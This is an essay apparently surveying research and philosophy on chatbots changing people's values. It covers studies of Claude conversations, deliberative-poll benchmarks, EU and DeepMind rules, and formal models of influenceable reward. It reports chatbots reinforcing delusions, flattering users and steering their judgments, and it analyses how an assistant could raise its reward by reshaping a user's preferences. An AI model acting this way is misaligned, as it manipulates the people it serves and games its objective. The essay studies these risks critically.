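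Following advice also doesn't imply a change of goals. If Nadia wants a promotion and a chatbot suggests that she ask her manager for a bigger project, she may do so to pursue a goal she already had. If she asked how to get promoted and came away intending to work part-time, that would suggest her goals had changed. Luettgau and colleagues measured mood and well-being before and after the conversation and found no lasting benefit over talking about hobbies, but they did not measure what people wanted from their lives.

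None of these trials measured life goals before and after a conversation. In a simple trial, participants could write down their most important goals for the next five years, discuss them with a chatbot, and write them down again a month later. The researchers would need a control group that thought about its goals without a chatbot, since people may revise their lists just because they have had time to reconsider them.

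### Delegated judgments in 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The researchers consider a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not true to their values, or their actions don't fit those values. They use Schwartz's definition of values.

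They illustrate the definition with someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. If an AI convinces this person that the forest is only scrubland, it has distorted their belief. If the person knows what is in the forest but the AI pressures them, without their realising it, into the view that economic needs should come first, it has distorted their value judgment.

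A transcript rarely reveals a user's own values, so the researchers could not directly measure whether value judgments were distorted. Instead, they measured the potential for distortion, which depends on how far users leave such judgments to the AI. At the mild level, a user occasionally asks Claude's opinion on a question of values. At the moderate level, the user treats Claude as the judge of right and wrong, for example by asking whether they are a good person. At the severe level, the user systematically leaves moral judgments to Claude. Claude models rated the conversations, and over 95% of their ratings were within one level of a human's.

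Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations had severe potential to distort value judgments. Less severe cases were more common, especially in conversations about personal matters. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to distort beliefs, value judgments or actions, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software development.

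Users almost always asked for Claude's verdict, most often about someone else's character, so Claude was usually not pressing its values on reluctant people. It might describe a partner as "toxic" or "narcissistic", and the user rarely objected. These verdicts are mostly moral judgments about particular people. Nadia could accept Claude's verdict that her partner is selfish and still value loyalty as much as before, though she might conclude that her partner doesn't deserve it.

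The researchers also looked for signs that potential distortion had become actual. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but found no case of an actually distorted value judgment. In about 50 of the cases involving actions, people had sent messages that Claude had written or helped with, often to a partner or relative, and many regretted it. Claude's summaries of these conversations include phrases such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition", which are illustrative and may not be exact quotations. Their regret suggests that these people still held the values the messages went against.

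For the same reason, regret is a poor way to detect changed values. Suppose a chatbot made Nadia care more about her career than about her partner. She might take the job, feel pleased and thank the chatbot. Her transcript would look much like one from someone who had received good advice. Similarly, most of the people who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret, presumably because they still held those beliefs.

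The researchers also saw each conversation in isolation, so they could not compare a user's values before and after it or find out whether a change lasted. Someone who realises a month later that a chatbot misled them has little reason to go back and tell it. Sharma and colleagues therefore warn against treating the absence of detected cases as evidence that there were none. But we can't assume that people adopted Claude's judgments either, since someone who asks a chatbot "am I wrong?" may ask friends too.

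Users' immediate reactions are not much help in identifying distortion, because they gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion more often than to the average conversation. Such conversations also became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't tell whether the increase came from changes in the models, in how much people trusted them, or in who left feedback.

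### Missions, delusions and attachment

The most dramatic reports of people changing come from individual cases. In 2023, a LessWrong user described becoming emotionally attached to a chatbot persona over several days of conversation. In some of the conversations Sharma and colleagues studied, Claude told users they were right to think they were prophets or had a mystical mission. In others, it agreed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, and treated technical glitches and coincidences as evidence. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026) describes an analysis in which chatbots frequently reinforced users' delusional and even dangerous beliefs.

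Most of these conversations were not brief. Those about persecution typically ran to 30 to 50 exchanges or more, and those in which people asked for verdicts on their relationships ranged from 15 to over 200. At two minutes per exchange, 30 to 50 exchanges would take 60 to 100 minutes, and a ten-minute limit would have cut most of these conversations short. Many of these users had probably had other conversations too. The false beliefs also tended to grow as a conversation went on, as users looked for confirmation, received it, and built further claims on it.

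Someone who believes they are a prophet will pursue new goals, but those goals may come from a false belief rather than new values. If a chatbot convinced Nadia that she alone could prevent a catastrophe, she might leave her job and her partner out of the same concern for other people she had always had. If she later realised the chatbot was wrong, we would expect her to give up the mission.

Case reports can't show how often chatbots cause such changes. People who are already developing delusions may seek out a chatbot because it keeps responding when others have stopped listening. An analysis that starts with delusional users also can't measure how many people had similar chats without becoming delusional.

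Some cases would occur by coincidence. Sharma and colleagues cite a figure of more than 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone. If one in 10,000 of them developed delusions in a given year for reasons unrelated to AI, that would be 80,000 people, and many of them would talk to ChatGPT about their beliefs. Chatbots may still harm such people. When Claude replies "CONFIRMED" to someone who thinks that intelligence agencies are following them, it plausibly makes matters worse even if it did not cause the delusion.

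Selection can also hide cases of value change. People write about an experience with a chatbot if it was frightening or strange, and journalists and doctors hear about those who come to harm. Someone who gradually became more ambitious over a year of chatting, and is happy about it, would probably not report it. If chatbots mostly change values in undramatic ways, we would learn very little about those changes from published cases.

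### One conversation or months of use

Trials with repeated conversations avoid some of these selection problems. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Some chatbots remembered earlier conversations or had a profile of the user, and others had neither. Over the five days, people changed their views of how competent and useful the chatbot was, and how close they felt to it also changed. These changes depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. However, all participants talked to a chatbot, so some of the changes might have come from answering the same questions every day.

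Akbulut and colleagues also found that seeking advice from AI can affect how willing people say they are to seek it from other people. This could affect people's values even if the chatbot never argues for any. Someone who discusses every important decision with the same chatbot has fewer chances to hear a friend disagree, and that kind of outside contact led most of the apparent converts from the Chinese prisons to drop their new views.

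Weak evidence suggests that long-term users spend less time with other people. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) describes a survey of 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented personas, 439 of whom answered again about a year later. Those who had kept using the chatbots for companionship tended to have lower well-being, which the researchers attribute to having less contact with people. But the researchers did not assign anyone to use a companion, so people may have turned to the chatbots because they were already lonely. Almost two thirds of the original group also did not return, and the researchers' statistical correction can't fully replace the missing answers. The survey was about well-being, not values.

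The field experiment on basic income is weaker evidence about the effects of long use than its length suggests, because the average participant received only about one of the intended arguments in eight weeks. To test whether long use changes values, researchers would need a chatbot that favours the same value in many conversations over several months. They would also need to give participants a values questionnaire at the beginning and again some time after the participants had stopped using the chatbot. Such an experiment might be hard to justify ethically, because the researchers would be trying to change people's values without telling them which ones.

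## When changing someone's values counts as manipulation

It seems wrong for a chatbot to secretly try to change people's values, even if it is polite and truthful, but it is hard to say why. In the comments under *Hacking humans*, one reader asked Armstrong whether brainwashing is worse than a quiet chat only because it is more effective. Armstrong was not certain, but thought effectiveness plays some role. He mentioned the stereotype of conservative parents who panic when their children go to university. He thought they object less to what or how the university teaches than to the prospect of their children's values changing. The reader then asked when such a change is bad.

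### Effectiveness or process

Someone could argue that changing a person's convictions is wrong when the method is too effective. On this view, brainwashing is wrong because its victims have almost no chance of keeping their old convictions. If an AI can change nearly anyone's convictions in ten minutes, the people who talk to it have no better chance, so the conversation is wrong for the same reason, however pleasant it is.

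Someone who objects to the process used to change a person's values would say that brainwashing is wrong because confinement, exhaustion and fear stop people from weighing reasons properly. On this view, a calm conversation in which a person hears true statements is acceptable even if it convinces nearly everyone, because the person can still weigh those statements as well as ever.

The first argument implies that it is wrong to show people a clear proof that there is no largest prime number, because the proof convinces nearly everyone who follows it. But showing them the proof wrongs nobody. The argument also implies that a cult may deceive its guests if nine in ten go home unconvinced, even though the deception still wrongs them.

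The second argument does not account for the selection of facts. An AI with access to a thousand true facts about a subject can present only the ten that support one side. Wise and colleagues' two chatbots both appealed to sound public finances, one to argue for more defence spending and the other to argue for less.

Armstrong's reply to the reader combines the two ideas. If an AI can convince any human of any belief under certain conditions, such as calm talk, then those conditions do not limit its power, and the process probably doesn't track the truth. Bayes' rule shows why:

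$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid \text{convinced})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{convinced})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{P(\text{convinced} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{convinced} \mid \text{false})}$$

Suppose mathematical arguments convince 90% of careful readers when the conclusion is true and 1% when it is false. The ratio of these rates is 90, so a convinced reader has good reason to trust the conclusion. If an AI convinces 99% of people whether the conclusion is true or false, the ratio is 1, and being convinced is no evidence at all. On this view, high effectiveness is harmless in itself, but an AI that can convince people equally well of any conclusion must be using a faulty process, even if nobody can identify a lie.

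Costello and colleagues' experiments on conspiracy theories show a milder version of this. When GPT-4o didn't have to be accurate, it was about as good at raising belief in a theory as at lowering it. Requiring accuracy made its persuasion depend more on what was true, though not entirely.

Armstrong adds that his condition is sufficient but not necessary. An AI that could convince people only of claims that profit its owner would not meet this condition, but it would still be a poor guide to the truth. The argument is also harder to apply to values, because philosophers dispute whether values can be true or false. Perhaps the closest equivalent is to ask whether the AI would still have changed the person's priorities if the person had had good reasons to keep them.

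### Four accounts and one chatbot

Suppose the firm that wants to hire Nadia secretly pays the company behind her chatbot to make potential recruits more ambitious. When she asks for help with her decision, the chatbot seems neutral, and everything it tells her is true. It asks what she would do with a larger team and points out that such offers are rare. It never brings up her partner, and when she does, it soon returns to her career. By the end, achievement matters more to her than before. She takes the job, and a year later she still has her new priorities and is happy with them.

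The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) separates ordinary manipulation, such as guilt trips and nagging, from "global manipulation", in which someone reprograms most of a person's mind through means such as brain surgery or indoctrination. Armstrong's scenario combines the two, because the AI achieves the result of global manipulation by means that look gentler than nagging. Nadia's case is less extreme, and most philosophical accounts of ordinary manipulation can be used to judge whether it counts as manipulation.

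One idea is that manipulation *bypasses reason*. Subliminal adverts would be the clearest example if they worked as well as people imagine, making people buy a drink without engaging their judgment. But we also call guilt trips manipulation, even though people who give in to them have often thought about it at length. Counting every non-rational influence as manipulation would include too much, such as dressing up for a job interview. Nadia's chatbot doesn't bypass her reason in the strict sense, because she consciously considers each point it raises.

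Some philosophers therefore think that manipulation *subverts* reason. According to Massimo Renzo, manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, and use the victims' own deliberation to do it. This fits Nadia's case better, since the chatbot's influence depends on her drawing conclusions from one-sided material. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that such accounts must specify which of the many kinds of reasons they refer to. The problem is especially serious when values change, because what Nadia has reason to do depends partly on what she values.

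Robert Noggle (1996) treats manipulation as a kind of trickery, in which the manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them. Beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and people should not pay too much attention to things that matter less to the choice. Shakespeare's Iago is a clear case, because he tricks Othello into false beliefs and unwarranted jealousy. A teenager who nags for a new phone is a counterexample, because nagging can work without giving the parents any false belief or inappropriate feeling.

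The chatbot seems to trick Nadia by directing too much of her attention to her career. It also lets her believe that it is neutral, although it never claims to be. But defenders of the trickery account disagree about which standard determines how much attention is too much. If it is the manipulator's own standard, a firm that sincerely thinks people worry too much about their partners isn't misdirecting her attention. If there is a correct standard, we need to know how much attention her career deserves, and the answer differs depending on whether we use her old values or her new ones.

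On a third account, manipulation is *pressure* that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a patient who takes a drug only because refusing would upset the doctor. But some manipulation works without pressure, as when Iago deceives Othello. Pressure can also be fair rather than manipulative. If the firm needs Nadia's answer by Friday because another candidate is waiting, the deadline puts fair pressure on her. The chatbot puts hardly any pressure on her, so this account gives no reason to object to it. The chatbot could still be manipulating her, because most philosophers who hold this account claim only that some manipulation is pressure.

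Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as *hidden influence*, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Gaslighting, in which someone makes a person doubt their own judgment, is a clear case, because it works only if the victim doesn't realise what is happening. Guilt trips and nagging are again counterexamples, since they are hard to miss. On this account, the chatbot manipulates Nadia. She knows she is talking to a chatbot and may expect it to influence her, but she can't easily find out that it is pushing her in a chosen direction.

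If the chatbot began by telling her that the firm had paid it to argue for the job, it would be more like a recruiter, and few people would call its one-sidedness manipulation. But the disclosure might not reduce the chatbot's effect on her. In the autocomplete experiments, the views of people who were warned that the assistant was biased shifted as much as everyone else's. Disclosure could therefore make the influence fairer without weakening it, and someone who objects to how effective the influence is would still object.

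Since each of these accounts misses clear cases, some philosophers combine them. Joel Rudinow, for example, defines manipulation as either deception or playing on a supposed weakness. Noggle's newer account (2025) treats all manipulation as causing mistakes, either by tricking people into a faulty belief or feeling or by pressuring them to act against their own better judgment. Shlomo Cohen thinks no strict definition is possible. In his view, an influence is more manipulative the more typical features of manipulation it has, such as secrecy, exploiting a vulnerability and unwanted effects.

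In practice, we may not need to settle on a definition of manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anne Barnhill suggests identifying the feature that made people suspect manipulation and asking whether it is a problem. In Nadia's case, that feature is the combination of a secret aim and a selection of facts that serves it. Either would be less worrying alone. For example, an advocate who is open about her aim may select facts, and a friend who privately hopes Nadia takes the job may still give her both sides.

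### Slants that nobody intended

The company behind the chatbot could reply that every adviser has to raise some consideration first. People defend *nudges* with the same argument. Nudges are subtle, non-coercive changes in how choices are presented, meant to help people choose better. A cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level, so it might as well be fruit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of Jones, who is travelling to a job interview on a crowded subway. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but this doesn't entitle Jones to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Likewise, all chatbots have some slant, but this doesn't entitle a company to choose one secretly for profit.

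A slant that nobody chose is harder to judge. Rahman and colleagues told their chatbots not to advocate any values, but people's priorities shifted towards personal values. If manipulation requires an intention, and chatbots have none, nobody manipulated these people. Some philosophers accept this conclusion but call such effects "manipulation-like". Others say manipulation requires no intention, or that designers can be responsible for it if they took too little care to prevent it.

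Michael Klenk proposes that influencing someone is manipulative when the influencer doesn't care whether their method reveals reasons to that person. This would cover some of the chatbots that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, which chose whichever reply a second model predicted would change the user's opinion most. Such a chatbot may give excellent reasons, but only when the second model predicts they will persuade best. On Klenk's account, an ordinary chatbot is less clearly manipulative, because developers also train it to be accurate and useful. But if a developer learns that its chatbot tends to make people more ambitious and does nothing to find out why, it becomes more plausible that the developer doesn't care whether the chatbot reveals reasons to users.

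### How a person came to hold a value

Other philosophers ask whether the resulting value is the person's own. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Alfred Mele imagines two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works extremely hard because nothing matters more to her than philosophy. Beth is just as talented but has many other interests. Their dean wants more work out of Beth and hires brainwashers, who give her Ann's values without her knowledge. Beth now wants to spend her days as Ann does, and she fully approves of her new values when she reflects on them.

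Ann and Beth would give the same answers on a values questionnaire, and each is content with her values. But Mele argues that only Ann holds her values autonomously, because of how the two women acquired them. Ann developed hers over the years, using her ability to assess and revise what she cares about. Brainwashers bypassed this ability in Beth and gave her values she can't in practice get rid of.

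Neither point clearly applies to Nadia. She thought about what the chatbot told her, and could presumably still change her mind. But suppose the dean had hired a very capable AI to talk Beth into Ann's values in ten minutes. Beth would have used her ability to assess values, but the outcome would have been certain from the start. One could reply that this ability must be able to affect the outcome, so that Beth would have kept her old values if she had good reasons to. This reply raises Armstrong's point about an AI that can convince anyone of anything again.

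John Christman proposed a different test in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). A desire is a person's own if they did not resist the process that produced it, or would not have resisted had they paid attention to it. The person must also be minimally rational, not be deceiving themselves, and be able to reflect without interference. In later work, Christman asks whether people would feel alienated from a value if they reflected on how they came to hold it.

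To apply this test, someone would show Nadia the firm's contract and the chatbot's instructions. If she feels betrayed and wants to rethink everything, her new priorities are not fully her own. If she says the questions were good regardless of who paid for them, her priorities are fully her own. The answer depends on her reaction under Christman's test, but under the hidden-influence account the chatbot manipulated her either way. Both may be right, because the firm could have treated her badly even if she later accepts the result.

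Some people have faced roughly this test. A few of the prisoners who seemed to convert in the Chinese prisons decided after their release that their captors had coerced them, and gave up their new views. In the conspiracy experiments, belief fell below its starting level once people learned that the chatbot had misled them, although they also received factual corrections. Researchers could apply the test to values by telling people about a directed chatbot's hidden instructions after a conversation, then measuring their value priorities again.

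### Changes that wrong nobody

A good account of manipulation should not classify the ordinary ways people's values change as manipulation. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul discusses experiences, such as having a first child, that can change what a person cares about and that nobody can fully imagine beforehand. Prospective parents can't work out from their present preferences whether they will like their new life, because those preferences may change once the child is born. Paul suggests that they can instead decide whether they want to discover what their new life and preferences will be like.

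Someone who used to care mainly about work may therefore end up with priorities they would once have found dull, though no one has wronged them. So a change can be fair even if the person never agreed to the particular new value. But in Nadia's case, someone else chose which value would change and hid this from her. Prospective parents also know that a large change is likely, whereas Nadia only wanted help with a decision.

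Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who try to acquire a value they don't yet have. A student may take a music class because she senses that classical music is worth loving, although it still bores her. Callard argues that such a person can rationally act on her partial grasp of the value and her expectation that she will understand it better later.

The music teacher may be as one-sided as Nadia's chatbot. She probably spends the whole term on what is good about Bach and never mentions other ways the students could spend their time. This seems fine because the students know what the class is for and chose it. If Nadia admired ambitious people and asked the chatbot to help her become one, the same questions about her career would be good coaching. So we can't tell from a transcript of the conversation alone whether the chatbot manipulated her. We also need to know what she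 asked for and what she knew.

Nora Ammann, an AI safety researcher, takes up Callard's idea in a series of posts on the value change problem (2023). Ammann argues that AI systems should neither treat people's values as fixed nor change them without restriction, because some changes are legitimate and others are not. Roughly, a change is legitimate if people can direct it themselves and correct its course, and illegitimate if the process damages their ability to do so. On this view, legitimacy comes in degrees. The chatbot weakened Nadia's control by hiding the direction of the change, but she can still talk to her partner and reconsider. A chatbot that also persuaded her to stop listening to her partner and friends would be much worse, because they are the people most likely to notice the change.

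### Values that approve their own origin

Asking Nadia whether she accepts the way her values changed has the same weakness as searching chat transcripts for regret, because she would judge the change by her new values. The more thoroughly an AI changes someone's values, the more likely that person is to be grateful, just as Beth would probably thank the dean.

Armstrong's argument about beliefs also applies to Nadia's gratitude. If the chatbot could have made her equally grateful for becoming less ambitious, her gratitude is no evidence that the change was good for her.

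Asking the earlier Nadia instead would favour whatever values she happened to have first. She would probably have rejected putting her career ahead of her partner. But someone who despises immigrants might also reject becoming more tolerant, and we would not conclude that a canvasser has wronged them by listening patiently and telling an honest story.

It may be better to ask the earlier Nadia whether she accepts the procedure, before she knows where it will lead. For example, would she agree to talk to a chatbot that secretly pushes people towards some value and mentions only one side? An ambitious person and a devoted partner could both refuse, since neither knows which way it will push. They could also both agree to a conversation that covers both sides. People can therefore sometimes agree on a procedure even if they disagree about the result, but a devout person may reject any procedure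 that treats their faith as open to question.

Another test is whether the new value survives opposition. Nadia could discuss it with her partner, with friends who turned down similar jobs, and with a chatbot that argues for the other side. If she gave it up within a week, it probably came from one-sided material. If she kept it, that would count in its favour, but only slightly if all her new colleagues are equally ambitious.

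### Deliberative polls as a measure of fair process

If people can agree on a fair procedure, researchers can check whether chatbots influence people in the same direction as it does. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens gives opinions on some proposals and reads balanced briefing materials. The participants then discuss the proposals in small groups, question competing experts and give their opinions again.

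The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. About half concerned how chatbots should behave, and the rest concerned taxes, benefits, voting rules and energy. They randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters of the participants were assigned to discuss a group of related proposals with the model, and the others chatted with it about travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and nobody had told the models to persuade people.

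About 44% of the people who discussed proposals said the conversation had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average change in either direction was 0.94 points for general political proposals and 1.30 for proposals about chatbots. Average opinions also tended to move the same way as in the polls, and this association was statistically significant for both sets of proposals (p = 0.02 and 0.01). The six models had similar effects. The association was not significant among people who talked about travel, but this group was only a third as large as the other group, so a similar association could have gone undetected.

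Deliberation in the polls reduced the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points, but the chats left it about the same. The overall spread of opinions fell in the polls and rose slightly after the chats, though not significantly more than in the control group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may flatter their users. A chatbot can tell each person what they want to hear, whereas people in a deliberative poll have to listen to others who disagree with them.

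The main problem with this method is that it measures fairness by results. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, concede that a model could move people in the right direction for the wrong reasons, for example with faulty arguments or by presenting only one side. A chatbot as slanted as Nadia's would pass if it happened to favour the side that gained support in the polls, while one that gave people better information than the polls' experts did could fail. A positive association across 65 proposals could also hide manipulation on one of them.

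The polls are not a perfect standard either. Someone has to choose the experts and write the briefing materials, and a different random sample might have moved in another direction, so the researchers do not want developers to train models to match the polls. They would treat a zero or negative association as concerning and use other tests alongside their own.

The method would be even harder to apply to values. Citizens have to live under the same tax law, so it makes sense to ask what they would think of it on average after deliberating. But if a thousand people deliberated about ambition and came to care less about it, this would not mean that Nadia should. She could still want a procedure like theirs, in which both sides are represented and she can question each of them. Researchers could test whether a chatbot represents both sides of a personal dilemma by counting the considerations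 it raises for each.

### The European ban and Google DeepMind's threshold

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, lists four conditions that must all be met for the ban on manipulation to apply.

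| Condition | Does Nadia's chatbot meet it? |
|---|---|
| Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it | Yes |
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Probably |
| The techniques materially distort behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | Arguably |
| This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm | Probably not |

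For the second condition, the Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include misdirection, which draws people's attention to some content so that they don't notice other content. The Commission also mentions influence on how people form values, opinions and decisions. No human has to intend the manipulation, since a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback.

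The third condition concerns behaviour, so it would not have been met if Nadia's values had changed but she had acted no differently. The chatbot's truthfulness would not be a complete defence, because the EU's highest court has ruled in consumer cases that even accurate information can mislead people if its presentation distorts their decision. Nadia also decided without knowing how the chatbot might affect her, and the Commission considers such knowledge part of an informed decision.

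The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. The European Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and says the effects on individuals must be material and significant. Nadia is happy in her better-paid job. If her relationship ended because of the move, she might suffer psychologically, but a regulator would have to show that the harm was reasonably likely and serious enough. The Commission also wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high.

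Few philosophers think manipulation must cause harm to be wrong. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to return, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. The manipulation helps her and is probably justified, but it would still have been better to help her without it. Lawmakers have reason to prohibit only some manipulation, since a ban on all of it could cover a great deal of advertising. According to *EU AI Act prohibited practices*, the EU's 2026 amendment added bans on AI-generated intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material, but the ban on manipulation still requires significant harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that no authority had announced any enforcement of Article 5 a year after its bans took effect in February 2025.

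Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold for harmful manipulation at which the company would require extra precautions. A model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts, and if this would reasonably lead to additional harm on a severe scale. The company calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

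This threshold depends mainly on effectiveness, meaning how much a model could change people and how much damage could follow. Google DeepMind (2026) also tests process, by measuring how readily a model uses manipulative tactics as well as how well it changes people's minds. Researchers compare models explicitly instructed to steer people with models that aren't, and with a group that uses no AI. They record attitudes and behaviour, neither of which measures values.

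Neither the European ban nor Google DeepMind's threshold would cover a change of values that does no obvious harm. A chatbot could make millions of people slightly more ambitious, leading some to work longer hours and see less of their families, without causing anyone harm that a regulator or the company would count as significant or severe.

Whether the chatbot harmed Nadia may also depend on which values we use to judge. By her old values, she gave up too much of her partner's happiness for a better job, but by her new ones, she made the right choice. She would judge by her new values, so she would tell a regulator that the chatbot hadn't harmed her.

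## What influenceable values mean for AI designed to serve them

Many researchers hope to make AI safe by building systems that learn what people want and help them get it. But if a system can change what people want, it can also succeed by making them want something easier to provide. Armstrong's post about the ten-minute conversation was mainly a warning about this.

A system could learn Nadia's preferences from what she says, what she chooses, or what she would like her preferences to be. Nadia would say there is nothing wrong with a pleasant ten-minute conversation, and she has several every day. She also wants to be the kind of person who listens to those who disagree with her. The system could conclude from any of these that it may talk to her. If talking is also the quickest way to change her goals, the system seems to have her permission to change them too.

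But Nadia's approval assumes that conversations will leave her goals much as they are. They have so far, so she has never had to decide what she thinks of one that changes them. Armstrong expects it to be hard to work out how much of people's approval depends on their understanding of the consequences.

A system that understood people well might notice the assumption and ask Nadia whether she would accept a conversation that turned her into an obedient follower. She would say no, so her preferences can rule out the extreme case when someone describes it to her. Smaller changes are harder to judge because she wants some conversations to change her, and her answer may depend on the wording. For example, "Would you like to worry less about your relationship?" and "Would you like to care less about your partner?" could describe the same conversation.

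### Engineered fanatics and yes-men

In *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, Armstrong looks for a way to detect when an AI is influencing human values. He assumes that drugs, brain surgery or extreme propaganda can give a person almost any values. An AI designed to satisfy human preferences would then pick the values easiest to satisfy and turn people into "engineered fanatics" who hold them.

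Which values an AI steers a person toward can depend on an arbitrary detail of how it scores outcomes. Suppose an AI can earn at most 6 points if Nadia wants time with her partner and 10 if she wants only a career. If it can influence her, it will steer her toward the career. Now suppose its designers double all the points for time with her partner. If the AI can't influence Nadia, this makes no difference, because the best plan for the goal she has is still the best plan. If it can, it will now steer her toward wanting time with her partner, which earns 12 points instead of 10. Armstrong therefore suggests that a system learns values honestly if people's final values don't depend sensitively on how its designers set it up.

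The AI might instead turn Nadia into a "yes-man" who agrees to whatever it suggests, like the obedient followers in Armstrong's ten-minute scenario. This would be useful to AIs with very different scoring rules, so the result would not depend on the details of the rule, and the test would detect nothing.

Another proposal is for the AI to serve Nadia's *counterfactual preferences*, the ones she would have had if the AI had not influenced her. The AI would then gain nothing by changing her. But Armstrong concedes that it isn't clear how to define such preferences. Without the AI, Nadia might have asked her ambitious friend for advice and ended up with the same new priorities. For someone who has talked to AI assistants since childhood, there may be no good answer to what they would have wanted otherwise. An AI that served these preferences would also ignore anything worthwhile that Nadia came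 to care about only because of the AI.

### One assistant, two goals

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the problem a mathematical form. In the standard model of a decision-making AI, a fixed reward function scores each step, and the AI looks for the policy with the highest expected total. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function depend on the person's state of mind, θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action *a* can change θ as well as the state of the world, *s*:

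$$P(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

The same event can now get different scores from the same person at different times, so designers have to choose whose scores count. Over *H* steps, three obvious choices are the person's initial values, their final values, and the values they hold at each moment:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0} \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H} \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}$$

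Suppose an assistant plans Nadia's time for three months. She now wants to balance her work and her partner, which is hard to arrange, so even a well-planned month is worth only 6 points to her. The assistant could instead plan all three months around her career and use the first to persuade her to care about little else. Career-focused months are easy to plan, and each would be worth 10 points to Nadia once her values had changed.

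| What happens in a month | Points by her present values | Points by the new values |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant balances work and partner | 6 | 3 |
| The assistant puts her career first | 2 | 10 |
| Nadia plans alone | 5 | 3 |

If the assistant balances work and partner, Nadia's values stay the same, and all three objectives give it 3 × 6 = 18 points. If it talks her into the new goal, the totals differ:

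- by her initial values, 2 + 2 + 2 = 6
- by her final values, 10 + 10 + 10 = 30
- by her values at each moment, 2 + 10 + 10 = 22

So an assistant that maximises her initial values would leave them alone, and the other two objectives would reward it for changing them.

The length of the plan matters too. Judged by her values at each moment, changing her goal loses 4 points in the first month and gains 4 in every later one, so it raises the total only if the plan lasts longer than two months. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person who can have only two reward functions and can't switch back after changing. If the long-run average reward is higher after the switch, an AI that plans far enough ahead will cause it despite a one-time loss. Planning only for the near future is not a reliable remedy. Clickbait, for example, brings reward at once but loses users' trust later,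 which is one reason YouTube looked into planning further ahead.

Judging an AI by a person's final values rewards influence even over a single month, by 10 points to 6. Carroll and colleagues think standard chatbot training resembles this objective, which is worrying. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers after reading them, and developers train the model to produce the kind they prefer. An answer can therefore win by first changing what the reader thinks. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over a long period are closer to the moment-by-moment objective, since each click reflects what the user wants at the time.

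### The same numbers for a music student

Designing an AI to serve a person's initial values can rule out changes the person might welcome. Suppose that Nadia asks a music app for the kind of songs she already knows, which are worth 6 points a month to her. The app could instead teach her to listen to Bach, which seems like a change she could welcome. A month of Bach is worth 2 points by her present taste but 10 by the taste she would acquire. These are the same numbers as before, so an app that maximises her initial values would never play her any Bach.

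Carroll and colleagues make the same point with an example of a recommender system that can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The same mathematics can also describe a different story in which the influence looks desirable. No formula that uses only these scores can distinguish the two cases, so someone has to judge which changes are legitimate.

They compare eight objectives in total. The table applies them to Nadia's assistant, with some of the names simplified.

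| Objective | Values that count | Plan for Nadia | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial values | Those she has now | Balance | Can lock in what she wants today |
| Final values | Those she has at the end | Career | Ignores her earlier objections |
| Moment by moment | Those she has each month | Career | Rewards influence that pays off later |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the assistant | Balance | Rules out improving on them |
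| Constrained | Those she has each month, which must develop as they would have without the assistant | Balance | May leave the assistant little to do |
| Short-sighted | Those she has now, planning one month at a time | Balance | Can still reward clickbait |
| Privileged | Those the designers consider correct | Depends on the designers | Someone must decide which values are correct |
| Unambiguous improvement | All of them | Balance | Often permits only inaction |

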